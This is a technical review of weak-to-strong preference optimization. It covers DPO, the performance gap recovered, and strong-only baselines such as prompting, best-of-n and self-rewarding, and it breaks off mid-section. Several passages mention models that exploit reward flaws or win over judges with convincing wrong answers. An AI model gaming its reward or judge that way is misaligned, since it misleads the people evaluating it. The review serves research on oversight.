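# Do weak-to-strong preference-optimization gains survive comparison with a strong model that improves itself?

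## What weak-to-strong preference optimization is and how its gain is measured

Weak-to-strong preference optimization trains a large language model, the strong student, on judgments about text from a smaller, less capable model, the weak supervisor. The supervisor first learns what people prefer from a set of trusted labels. After the student trains on the supervisor's judgments, researchers check whether a judge (usually another language model) rates the student's responses higher than before. Published papers mostly find that it does. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the weak supervisor, because a strong model can often improve without one, whether through a better prompt, by choosing among its own answers, or by training on its own judgments.

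### Small models as stand-ins for human overseers

Developers steer today's chat models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate responses and training makes the highly rated kind more common. This works as long as people can tell a good response from a bad one, which they probably couldn't do for a million lines of very complicated code. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI paper that started this line of work, gives this example and proposes studying the problem by analogy. A small model stands in for the human, and a large model stands in for the system that the human cannot check. Both models already exist, the experiment needs no human raters, and the experimenter has the right answers.

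The procedure takes three training runs. A small model trains on correct labels and then labels fresh examples, mistakes included. A large model trains on those labels. A second copy of the large model trains on correct labels and serves as a ceiling. Burns and colleagues then compute the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

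A value of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that it reached the ceiling. On 22 text classification datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On the preference data behind ChatGPT, students usually recovered roughly 10%. The preference setting is the closest to the present topic, but the team measured only how accurately a reward model (a model that gives a response a numerical score) predicted human choices. They did not train a chat model against it.

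Burns and colleagues argue that a strong student can outdo its weak supervisor because the supervisor doesn't have to teach it a new skill, only "elicit what the strong model already knows". If that is right, weak supervision is one of several ways to elicit that knowledge. They tried another on seven of their tasks and found that, for the largest models, a prompt with five solved examples became competitive with fine-tuning. They also concede that their tests may make elicitation artificially easy, since the pretraining text already contains human-level work on similar tasks. Their other main caveat is that future models will probably be very good at predicting human errors, and so at copying them, while large models today seem rather bad at copying the errors of small ones.

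Most of these experiments used class labels, which can be checked against an answer key. The theory also relies on tasks with correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives error bounds for classification, and for regression shows that under certain assumptions the student beats its teacher by at least the amount they disagree. Open-ended text, such as advice on a difficult email, has no answer key, so the score comes from a judge whose preferences, for instance about length or tone, affect the result. A model trained on human labels is also no longer a sure ceiling, and the weak model can pass on much more than a class label. The only generative task in the 2023 paper was predicting a single chess move, and the paper left complicated generative tasks to later work.

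### Preference pairs, the DPO loss and the implicit reward

A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Before training on such pairs, a model normally goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to reproduce given responses. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model becomes the reference model, and preference training keeps the model being trained close to this reference.

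The usual way of training on pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It starts from the standard goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to maximize a reward $r(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$, minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. That problem has an exact solution, and taking logarithms turns it around so that the reward stands alone:

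$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward: the log-ratio of a response's probability after and before preference training, times a constant. The normalizer $Z(x)$ is far too expensive to compute. Luckily it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, makes the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ a function of the difference between their rewards, $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. In that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model:

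$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)\big],\qquad \hat r_i=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}\quad\text{for } i=w,\,l$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are their implicit rewards, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the same derivation and notes that the closeness constraint enters the loss through the reference model.

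The constant $\beta$ controls how far the student can move from the reference model. For the chosen response to count as 90% likely to win, its odds against the rejected one must rise 81-fold relative to the reference model when $\beta=0.5$, and about 3.5 billion-fold when $\beta=0.1$. A small shift on each of a few hundred tokens adds up to the larger change. Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, explain that too high a $\beta$ leaves the student close to a copy of its starting point, while too low a $\beta$ lets it drift until it exploits flaws in the reward and loses skills it had.

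Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient of the loss gives a pair more weight the more strongly the student's implicit reward ranks the rejected response above the chosen one. This concentrates training on the student's mistakes if the labels can be trusted, but with labels from a weak model, it also puts more weight on pairs where the student was right and the supervisor was wrong.

### What the weak model can supply

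The published methods differ in what crosses from the small model to the large one.

In the simplest setup, the weak model only labels which of two responses it didn't write is better, perhaps with a degree of confidence. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) uses this setup. The natural strong-only comparison is to have the strong model label the same pairs.

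A weak model can also supply the change in its own probabilities from preference training. By the derivation above, any model with checkpoints from before and after preference training can serve as a reward model, because the log-ratio of the two checkpoints' probabilities gives a score to any response. Zhu and colleagues train the strong student so that its own log-ratio follows the weak model's, up to a scaling factor. In an appendix, they also tried the strong-model counterpart, which uses the strong model's own change under preference training.

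Finally, the weak model can write responses that the strong model learns to imitate or avoid. These responses convey much more than a label does, including the weak model's style and factual errors. In the self-improvement comparison, the strong model writes the responses itself.

### Reported gain and supervision gain

A typical abstract gives the reported gain, which is the weak-to-strong result minus the starting model's result. Zhu and colleagues, for example, give the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter model before and after their method. (A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers a model's response to a fixed opponent's.) *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead subtracts the weak supervisor's accuracy from the student's. This is reasonable if the aim is to show that the student surpassed its supervisor, but a strong model might do that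 without any weak labels.

What bears on the weak supervisor's contribution is the supervision gain, the weak-to-strong result minus the best matched strong-only baseline. A strong-only baseline is a comparison in which the strong model improves without any signal from the weak supervisor. The two gains are linked by simple arithmetic:

$$\text{reported gain}=\text{supervision gain}+(\text{best strong-only result}-\text{starting model})$$

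The bracketed term is what the strong model could have achieved without the weak one. Unless a paper measures it, readers cannot tell how much of the reported gain came from the weak model.

In this example with invented numbers, a strong model and several improved versions of it answer 500 test prompts, and a judge compares each answer with that of a fixed opponent. Best-of-8 means sampling eight responses and keeping the one the strong model scores highest. Self-rewarding means training the model on pairs of its own responses, ranked by its own judgment. This can carry over judging biases, such as favoring long answers or its own writing. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026) lists both among the known faults.

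| Version of the strong model (all numbers invented) | Win rate | Lead of weak-to-strong |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on responses the weak model wrote | 27% | 20 points |
| Starting model | 30% | 17 points |
| Starting model with a better prompt | 35% | 12 points |
| Best-of-8 by its own judgment | 41% | 6 points |
| DPO on human labels | 42% | 5 points |
| Self-rewarding | 44% | 3 points |
| Weak-to-strong | 47% | – |

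The reported gain is 17 points and the supervision gain is 3. With 500 prompts, each win rate near 45% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 3 points if the errors are independent, and usually somewhat less if both use the same prompts. The weak supervisor might therefore have contributed nothing, even though an abstract could truthfully report a 17-point improvement. If best-of-8 and self-rewarding each scored 33% instead, the best strong-only baseline would be the better prompt at 35%, and the supervision gain would rise to 12 points while the reported gain stayed at 17.

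### What a matched comparison holds fixed

A strong-only baseline is only worth subtracting if it had the same chances as the weak-to-strong run. Six things have to match.

- Prompts. Both runs train on the same prompts, in the same number. A method that also filters out difficult prompts has changed two things at once.
- Gold labels, the trusted labels an experiment starts from. The weak supervisor got its preferences from somewhere: in the set-up of Le and colleagues it trains on gold labels for half of the data and then relabels the other half for the student. The strong-only run should be free to use that first half as well. Afzali and colleagues include a baseline of this kind, training the strong model directly on the labelled portion, and their weak-label route comes out ahead at every split they report. A tougher rival would let the strong model learn to label from the same portion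 and then label the rest itself.
- Candidate responses. Text teaches even when nobody ranks it. When Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned their reward models on the responses in the preference data, ignoring the preferences, the share of the gap recovered rose by roughly 10–20%. Public preference sets often contain responses from much stronger models, so a run that trains on them has an advantage over one restricted to the student's own samples.
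- Training rounds. Self-rewarding usually repeats its cycle of sampling, ranking and training. Three rounds of one method against a single round of the other tell us little about where the signal should come from.
- Tuning effort. Each run gets the same number of tries at $\beta$, the learning rate and the prompt wording, and the choice among them is made on prompts outside the test set. The same goes for picking the best strong-only baseline, since the highest of several noisy test scores is likely to be a lucky one.
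- Evaluation. Judge, opponent, test prompts and sampling settings stay the same, and the cost of extra samples at answering time goes on the record, because best-of-8 pays for eight responses where a trained model pays for one.

Afzali and colleagues keep the response pairs fixed across label sources, which is good practice. Their metric is how often a reward model scores the trained model above its SFT checkpoint. They train that checkpoint on the chosen responses, which depend on the label source, so the human-label and weak-label runs start from different checkpoints. If each run is compared with its own checkpoint, the two percentages measure gains over different baselines.

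Many papers offer a different comparison as their main evidence, showing that the weak-to-strong model beats one trained on human labels. This comparison leaves out the strong model's own labels, which may beat human labels too. Human preference labels are noisy because annotators disagree with each other and with themselves, so a model of any size could do better by labeling consistently. The two sets of labels can also be weighted differently. For example, Afzali and colleagues' method gives more weight to pairs on which the weak model is confident, while the human labels in their comparison all count equally, so part of the lead may come from the weighting.

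Beating plain fine-tuning on the weak model's output shows even less. A strong model trained to imitate a weaker one can end up worse than it began, as in the first row of the invented table, and then the lead over that baseline is larger than the reported gain. A comparison with plain, unweighted weak labels avoids this problem, but both methods still use the weak supervisor. The comparison can therefore show which method makes better use of the weak signal, but testing whether the student needed that signal requires a run without it.

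## The strong model with a better prompt or its own choice among samples

Two of the strong-only baselines don't change the model's weights. One changes the text before the question, and the other samples several answers and has the model pick one. Both are easy to set up, so there is little reason to omit them from a weak-to-strong paper. The share of a reported gain they would account for depends on the starting checkpoint and on how well the model can tell its good answers from its bad ones.

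### Instructions, principles and worked examples

A prompt can tell the model what to do ("list the steps"), state principles such as honesty, or show example questions with good answers before the real question. The best-known test of such prompts used base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained as assistants. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) wrote one fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens, called URIAL, which contains a statement of principles and three example answers in the style of a polished chatbot. OpenAI's models then scored answers to 1,000 instructions on aspects such as helpfulness and clarity, using a scale of 1 to 5. Llama 2 7B averaged 2.90 with a bare template, 3.18 with plainly written examples and 4.33 with URIAL. Its official chat version, trained with SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback,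 averaged 4.47. Two stronger base models scored higher with URIAL than their official tuned versions did.

That result has not held up well. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) added newer models and compared the same prompt with official tuned models on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions that GPT-4 scores out of ten.

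| Base model | Lin and colleagues' test (out of 5): prompt / tuned version | MT-Bench (out of 10): prompt / tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.33 / 4.47 | 4.83 / 6.53 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 4.63 / 4.44 | 6.67 / 6.85 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.74 / 4.67 | 7.11 / 7.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 6.13 / 8.00 |
| Llama 3 70B | – | 6.40 / 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | – | 6.50 / 8.99 |

Part of the shortfall comes from a flaw in the prompt, whose examples all stop after one turn. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 6.13 to 6.87, still well short of 8.00.

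They also tested which parts of the prompt mattered. Removing the stated principles made no clear difference, while removing examples lowered the first-turn score. Llama 3.1 8B scored almost as high with the three example answers alone as with the full examples (6.83 against 6.95). Answers to the wrong question from the same category were no better than no examples, and answers from a different category lowered the score to 3.73. The examples seem to convey mostly what a good answer looks like. If a strong model also learns mostly style from a weak supervisor's labels, a prompt could supply much of what it learns.

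The sampling settings mattered about as much as the examples. With the temperature at zero (always taking the likeliest next word) and a penalty on repetition, the base Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples, against 7.00 with URIAL. At higher temperatures the base model did much worse, while the tuned model hardly changed. If a weak-to-strong paper samples both models at a high temperature, some of the student's gain may come from training having made it less sensitive to temperature, and the starting model could have gained the same points by sampling at a lower one.

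A prompt can also overfit the benchmark used to choose it. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates for the fourth example in a prompt and kept the one with the best MT-Bench score. That raised Llama 3.1 8B from 6.95 to 7.61 on MT-Bench's first turn, and from 7.28% to 8.61% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a win-rate benchmark they had not used to choose the example. Mistral 7B v0.2 also gained on MT-Bench, but its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 8.22% to 7.53%. A prompted baseline therefore needs its own development prompts, as $\beta$ does.

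Later prompting work has improved base models' answers a bit more. In *RIDE*, Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025) scored candidate examples by how much each one improved a base model's answers, then had GPT-4o rewrite the best in a longer, more structured and friendlier style. Their prompts beat the best earlier baseline by 0.22 points out of 5 on Lin and colleagues' instructions and by up to 0.32 on MT-Bench. But GPT-4o's help makes this a poor strong-only baseline. A version without that help would take its examples from the gold labels used to train the weak supervisor, and a few dozen might be enough. Zhao and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning. With the same examples, up to 50, the two methods gave Mistral 7B about equal first-turn scores. For Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more examples to match a prompt with 20 to 30. Fine-tuning was clearly better on the second turn.

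For models that already follow instructions, the evidence is thinner and the gains vary widely. The automatic prompt optimizer in *P3* (2025) raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 76.6 to 78.0 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, while one rival optimizer raised it by 0.3 points and another did not raise it at all. In *P-Aligner*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to rewrite users' instructions before they reach the main model, and report average win-rate gains of 28.35% for GPT-4 Turbo and 8.69% for a preference-tuned Gemma 2. Both systems use a second model, so neither shows what the strong model can do unaided.

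In *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026), optimizing the prompt separately for each model changed the rankings, including which model came first on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. So a weak-to-strong student that beats its starting checkpoint when both use the same prompt might not beat it when each has its own optimized prompt.

The student in a weak-to-strong experiment has usually had SFT but no preference training, which puts it between the base models in the table and a finished chat model. Prompting would probably help it less than it helps a base model, but only a measurement on the checkpoint itself would show how much less.

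### Best-of-n with a perfect judge

For best-of-n, the strong model samples several answers at a temperature above zero so that they differ. It can then pick one by scoring each answer, comparing the answers in pairs, or reading the whole list and choosing the best.

With a perfect judge and no ties, the best of n answers beats one fresh sample from the same model with probability n/(n+1). *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives a short counting argument for this. If the model produces n + 1 answers, with n going to best-of-n and one serving as the opponent, each answer is equally likely to be the best. The opponent therefore wins with probability 1/(n+1), and best-of-n wins the rest of the time. Ties lower its win rate.

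The same result comes out of the formula for the distribution of selected answers in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024). Let $q$ be an answer's quality rank among the model's own answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Selection multiplies the chance of an answer at rank $q$ by $nq^{n-1}$, and an answer at rank $q$ beats a fresh sample with probability $q$:

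$$P(\text{win})=\int_0^1 n\,q^{\,n-1}\cdot q\;dq=\frac{n}{n+1}$$

That makes 67% for two samples, 80% for four, 89% for eight and 94% for sixteen. Most of the benefit comes from the first few samples.

These percentages don't carry over to benchmarks, where the opponent is another model's fixed answer. Suppose the strong model beats that answer 30% of the time overall, and a perfect judge picks the best of eight samples. If the model's chance is 30% on every prompt, best-of-8 wins $1-0.7^8$, or 94%, of the time, because only one of the eight samples has to win. If the model always wins on 30% of prompts and never on the others, best-of-8 stays at 30%. Real models fall in between, so the benchmark gain has to be measured.

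### What judging errors cost

For two samples the effect of a noisy judge is easy to work out. The better of the two beats a fresh sample with probability 2/3. The worse one wins only when the fresh sample is the worst of all three, with probability 1/3. If the judge picks the better answer with probability $p$, whatever the difference in quality, then:

$$P(\text{win})=p\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}+(1-p)\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}=\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{p}{3}$$

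A judge that guesses ($p=0.5$) gives a win rate of 50%. A judge that is right seven times out of ten ($p=0.7$) gives about 57%, so it adds only 7 of the 17 points that a perfect judge would add.

It also matters which pairs the judge gets wrong. If all of its mistakes fall on the 30% of pairs that are closest in rank, the same 70% accuracy gives a win rate of about 64%, because the answers it wrongly picks are only slightly worse. If they all fall on the 30% that are furthest apart, the win rate drops to about 48%, worse than not selecting at all. A judge that can be fooled by fluent nonsense has the second problem. Most judging benchmarks report only pairwise accuracy, which is the same in both cases.

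### How well models rank their own answers

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this with what they call the generation-verification gap. Let $J(f)$ be the average true score of model $f$'s answers, and $J(f_{\text{kept}})$ the average after discarding those that the model itself rates low:

$$\text{gap}(f)=J(f_{\text{kept}})-J(f)$$

A positive gap means that the model's own judgment contains usable information. The experiments used 128 sampled answers per question from base models. On math, the gap was zero or negative for the smallest models and for Llama 2 7B under nearly every judging method. It was positive for medium and large models that reasoned before judging. Relative to the room left for improvement, the gap grew steadily with pretraining compute under some judging methods. On 4-by-4 sudoku, only the largest models gained, but they gained a lot. Filtering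 raised Qwen2 72B's accuracy from 9% to 26%.

On trivia questions, they found gaps of less than one percentage point at every size they list. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found a robust gap in experiments on invented facts, though only over a certain range of exposure to the facts in training. It uses this result to dispute the obvious explanation for the small trivia gaps, that a model which doesn't know a fact can't check it either.

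These figures are probably generous, since Song and colleagues report them at the filtering threshold that worked best. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is less favorable. It had models choose the best of their own sampled answers and compared the choice with a random pick from the same samples. In 54 of 56 tests there was no significant improvement, and the two exceptions were small gains on trivia. On MT-Bench, the closest of the tasks to chat preferences, Llama 3 70B scored 6.32 with random picks and 6.46 with its own choices, while Llama 2 70B fell from 4.87 to 4.75. With only 160 scored answers, such a test could easily miss a modest gain, and the fairly low sampling temperature made the candidates more alike. The paper therefore doesn't show that self-selection is useless, but it does give reason to check that it works before relying on it.

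*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of selection on instruction following, called JETTS. Each generator gave ten answers, one at temperature zero and nine at temperature 1, and a judge chose among them. The score is the fraction of the gap between the temperature-zero answer and perfect selection that the judge closes. Picking at random scored about −0.19 averaged over all tasks, so a random sample is noticeably worse than the temperature-zero answer. This makes n/(n+1) less impressive, because it counts wins against a random sample, and a judge can beat a random sample and still do no better than a single temperature-zero answer.

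Llama 3.1 8B, the only judge in the test without special training for judging, chose answers that were about as good as the temperature-zero answers, averaged over the models whose answers it ranked. Models of similar size that were trained as judges did significantly better on instruction following. But while selection helped on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo decides which answer is better, it failed on IFEval, where a program checks whether the answer obeyed the instruction. These judges may be better at predicting which answer another language model will rate higher than at detecting a missed requirement.

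Zhou and colleagues found that judges generally chose better when they compared answers in pairs than when they scored each one separately. Judges that gave scores were so lenient that several answers, sometimes all ten, tied for first place, which left the choice to chance. Song and colleagues saw the same leniency when models scored their own answers on a scale of 1 to 10. Every model's most common score was 10.

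Self-judgment looks more promising in training. *Grad2Reward* (2026) compares judges for training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on open-ended medical and scientific questions. The model did nearly as well when it judged its own answers as it did with judges of 7 to 30 billion parameters. The method gets a more detailed signal from the judge than a choice among finished answers, so the result may not apply to best-of-n.

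When Song and colleagues let models of different sizes judge each other's answers, the gain rose with the judge's size and fell with the generator's. A smaller model judging a larger one did not always produce a gain. This suggests that the strong model should choose among its own answers better than the weak one can. But the small judges had seen only a few examples in the prompt, whereas a weak supervisor trains on gold labels first, and Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that such training matters a lot. In their instruction-following tests, trained judges helped on average even when they were about a tenth of the generator's size. A small trained judge may well beat a large untrained one, so a matched best-of-n baseline should let the strong model train as a judge on the same gold labels.

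### When selection rewards the wrong thing

Drawing more samples gives best-of-n a better chance of finding an excellent answer, but also of finding one that exploits the judge's weaknesses. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows that judges without a reference answer tend to accept wrong answers that look right, and that this problem arises when selecting among samples for code and competition math, even without any training. On grade-school math, making the judge commit to its own answer before using the candidate cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to about 1%. That remedy doesn't transfer easily to chat, where a request such as advice on a difficult email has no single answer to commit to.

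How much a flawed judge hurts also depends on the metric. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) analyzes selection by an imperfect learned reward and finds that best-of-n is about as good as any method that samples answers and scores them when the goal is a high win rate, but that better methods exist when the goal is a high average reward. A win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one equally as losses, so a rare terrible choice barely lowers it. Best-of-n is therefore a more demanding baseline for weak-to-strong papers that report win rates than for those that report average reward.

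### Paying at every query or once

Best-of-n uses more compute per query than a trained student, and judging the answers can take more than the extra sampling. Comparing every pair among ten answers takes 45 comparisons. If each answer is 400 tokens long, the model generates 4,000 tokens and processes another 36,000 to compare them, not counting any explanations of its verdicts. Scoring each answer separately reduces the 36,000 to 4,000 but selects less well. A long prompt adds much less compute because, as Lin and colleagues point out, a fixed prompt can be processed once and stored.

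Comparing best-of-10 with a trained student that answers once is therefore unfair to the student. A win for the student is stronger evidence because of this disadvantage, but a win for best-of-10 may only reflect its extra compute, and the student could improve in the same way by choosing among ten of its own answers. One fair comparison gives both models the same number of samples and the same amount of judging. The student also has some unfair advantage, because it has had a training run that the prompted or sampled model has not.

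Distillation deals with both problems. The strong model draws n answers to each training prompt, selects the one it judges best, and trains on the selected answers with ordinary SFT. It then answers each query once, so it has trained on the same prompts as the weak-to-strong student and uses the same compute per query. *Faster WIND* (2024) gives the compute needed to draw n samples per query as the reason for distilling. *BOND* (2024) goes further by training the model to match the whole distribution of best-of-n answers, which is the original distribution with good answers weighted up, as in the formula above. BoNBoN's analysis finds that this distribution is close to the best available trade-off between win rate and distance from the starting model, the same trade-off that $\beta$ controls in DPO. Distilled best-of-n is therefore a serious alternative to preference training, at least when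 the judge is good.

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that one round of distillation can at best match best-of-n from the starting model. In the invented table of the previous section, best-of-8 reached 41% and weak-to-strong 47%, so perfect distillation would let the strong model reach 41% with a single answer, still 6 points behind. Real training runs can do worse or better than the selected answers. When Song and colleagues trained 7- and 14-billion-parameter models on their own filtered math answers, the first round raised accuracy by more than filtering had, because the models also learned to put the answer in the required format. A weak-to-strong student can learn formatting in the same way, and a distilled baseline gives the strong model the same chance.

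A single round may still understate what the strong model can do alone. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates of 7.33% for a rejection-sampling baseline and 19.69% for the best iteration of self-rewarding, which also learns from the answers the model ranked low.

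## Training the strong model on its own judgments

In self-rewarding, each round of training changes the model that labels the data for the next round, so both improvements and errors can compound.

### One round, step by step

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned the base model Llama 2 70B on a small set of human-written examples. One round of self-rewarding then had five steps.

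1. A separate chat model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new prompts modeled on human-written ones.
2. The model being trained sampled four answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.7.
3. The same model graded each answer out of five. The grading instructions give one point each for relevance, for covering a substantial part of the question, for answering its basics in a useful way, for reading as a clear and well-organized assistant's reply, and for expert quality. The model graded every answer three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.
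4. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. Prompts on which the two scores tied dropped out.
5. The model trained on these pairs with DPO, at $\beta=0.1$. The resulting model wrote and graded the answers for the next round.

Before self-rewarding, the fine-tuned model had a win rate of 9.94% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0. One round raised it to 15.38%, and a second raised it to 20.44%. The paper counts the initial fine-tuning as its first iteration. Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta had tuned with more than a million human annotations, scored 13.87%.

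Some of that gain may come from longer answers, since the average length more than doubled over the two rounds. Human raters also preferred the later models in a blind comparison on 50 prompts, but the raters were the paper's authors. Self-rewarding lowered the model's accuracy on tests with an answer key, from 57.5% to 53.1% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and from 35.5% to 31.9% on a trivia benchmark.

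The method still depends on human supervision. The seed data include 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging, which the team built from human rankings. A fine-tuned model wrote the justifications and scores, and the team kept those that agreed with the human order. Adding the judging examples raised the model's accuracy at predicting human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-rewarding then raised it only to 81.7%. Most of the improvement in judging therefore came from human labels. Without the judging examples, the model gave nearly every answer a 4, which produced so many ties that only 541 pairs were left to train on in the first round and 429 in the second. The resulting models did much worse.

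Training also relied on outside help from Claude 2, whose comparisons of successive checkpoints on 253 validation prompts were used to decide when to stop. A strong-only baseline can fairly use the human seed labels if the weak supervisor has the same ones. Claude 2's help is harder to justify, and a matched comparison would either remove it or give it to both runs.

Yuan and colleagues also tried a method close to the distilled baseline of the previous section. They expanded the fine-tuning data with 11,254 answers that the model had scored a perfect 5. The resulting model won 29% of direct comparisons with the ordinary fine-tuned model and lost 30%. The rejected answers seem to matter, though a perfect score from a lenient judge is a weaker filter than choosing the best of several answers to the same prompt.

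### Training the judge as well

The self-rewarding loop trains the model to write better answers, and any improvement in its judging is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds training for the judge. The model grades each answer several times. It then takes on a third role, the meta-judge, in which it compares two of its own gradings and picks the more accurate one. DPO trains the model on the resulting preference pairs of gradings along with the pairs of answers.

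The experiment started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, a finished chat model. Each of four rounds used 5,000 prompts, seven answers per prompt and 11 gradings per answer, or 385,000 gradings a round. To stop answers from growing longer, the team chose the shortest answer among those with scores near the top as the preferred one, and the longest among those near the bottom as the rejected one. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-controlled win rate, which corrects statistically for differences in length, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same loop without the meta-judge reached 35.5%.

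The meta-judge made less difference on Arena-Hard. The model finished at 29.1% with it and 27.3% without it, with 95% intervals of about two points either way. The original model scored 20.6%, and fine-tuning on the judging examples of Yuan and colleagues raised this to 24.2% before the first round. So a little over half of the ordinary loop's improvement on that benchmark came from training on human rankings.

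When a separate 34-billion-parameter reward model chose the answer pairs, the win rate after one round was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% when the 8-billion-parameter model judged its own answers. The team suspects that the larger judge preferred long answers. Whatever the reason, an outside judge is not necessarily better than the student's own judgment, even when it is about four times the student's size.

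### Using the model's own implicit reward

A model trained with DPO can score answers without writing out judgments, because its implicit reward assigns a number to every response. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this reward, minus a length penalty, to rank 16 sampled answers per prompt. They set the penalty so that chosen and rejected answers had about the same average length. They then mixed the new pairs with some of the original preference data, ran DPO, and repeated the process once. This is the closest strong-only counterpart to the method of Zhu and colleagues, who take the implicit reward from a weak model. It requires a strong model that has already been trained on trusted preferences.

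The table gives AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates by round. Yuan and colleagues' figures are raw win rates and the rest are length-controlled. "Start" is the model just before its first round.

| Source | Starting model | Source of the ranking | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned | Own grades | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 | – | – |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Own grades | 25.5 | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
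| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Own grades, trained judge | 25.5 | 27.9 | 32.7 | 35.5 | 39.4 |
| Chen and colleagues | Zephyr 7B | Own grades | 12.7 | 15.4 | 14.1 | – | – |
| Chen and colleagues | Zephyr 7B | Implicit reward | 12.7 | 19.0 | 20.7 | – | – |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B after DPO | Own grades | 18.2 | 20.3 | 21.8 | – | – |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B after DPO | Implicit reward | 18.2 | 25.1 | 27.6 | – | – |

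The implicit reward looks clearly better than the model's own grades, but the comparison favors the implicit reward. The grading model had no training as a judge, which Yuan and colleagues had found to matter a lot. Length probably explains much of the remaining gap. Without the length penalty, Zephyr reached only 13.3% after one round of training on implicit rewards. Mixing in the original data raised that to 15.9%, about the same as the 15.4% it reached using its own grades. The description of the grading run includes no length penalty.

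A direct test on 500 pairs of the model's own answers provides better evidence for the implicit reward, which agreed with GPT-4o's preference on 69.8% of them. A conventional reward model trained on the same data agreed on 62.4%, and one trained on 555,000 pairs agreed on 65.6%. The implicit reward of a student already trained with DPO may therefore be a better judge of the student's answers than a separate reward model.

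### Preferences that the strong model can and cannot supply

Yuan and colleagues' model needed human examples to judge well. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, ask how far a base model can get with none. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels that fit together. For preference data, each item is a claim that answer A is better than answer B, and the label is true or false. A set of labels $D$ gets the score

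$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all other labeled items}\big)-I(D)$$

where $P$ is the probability the model gives to label $y_i$ after reading the other items with their labels, and $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as A beating B and B beating A. The constant $\alpha$ balances the two terms. The search begins with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an item, gives it the label that the model finds likeliest in view of the others, and repairs any contradictions. If the score rises, the new label stays. If the score falls, the label occasionally stays anyway, which helps the search escape a poor early guess.

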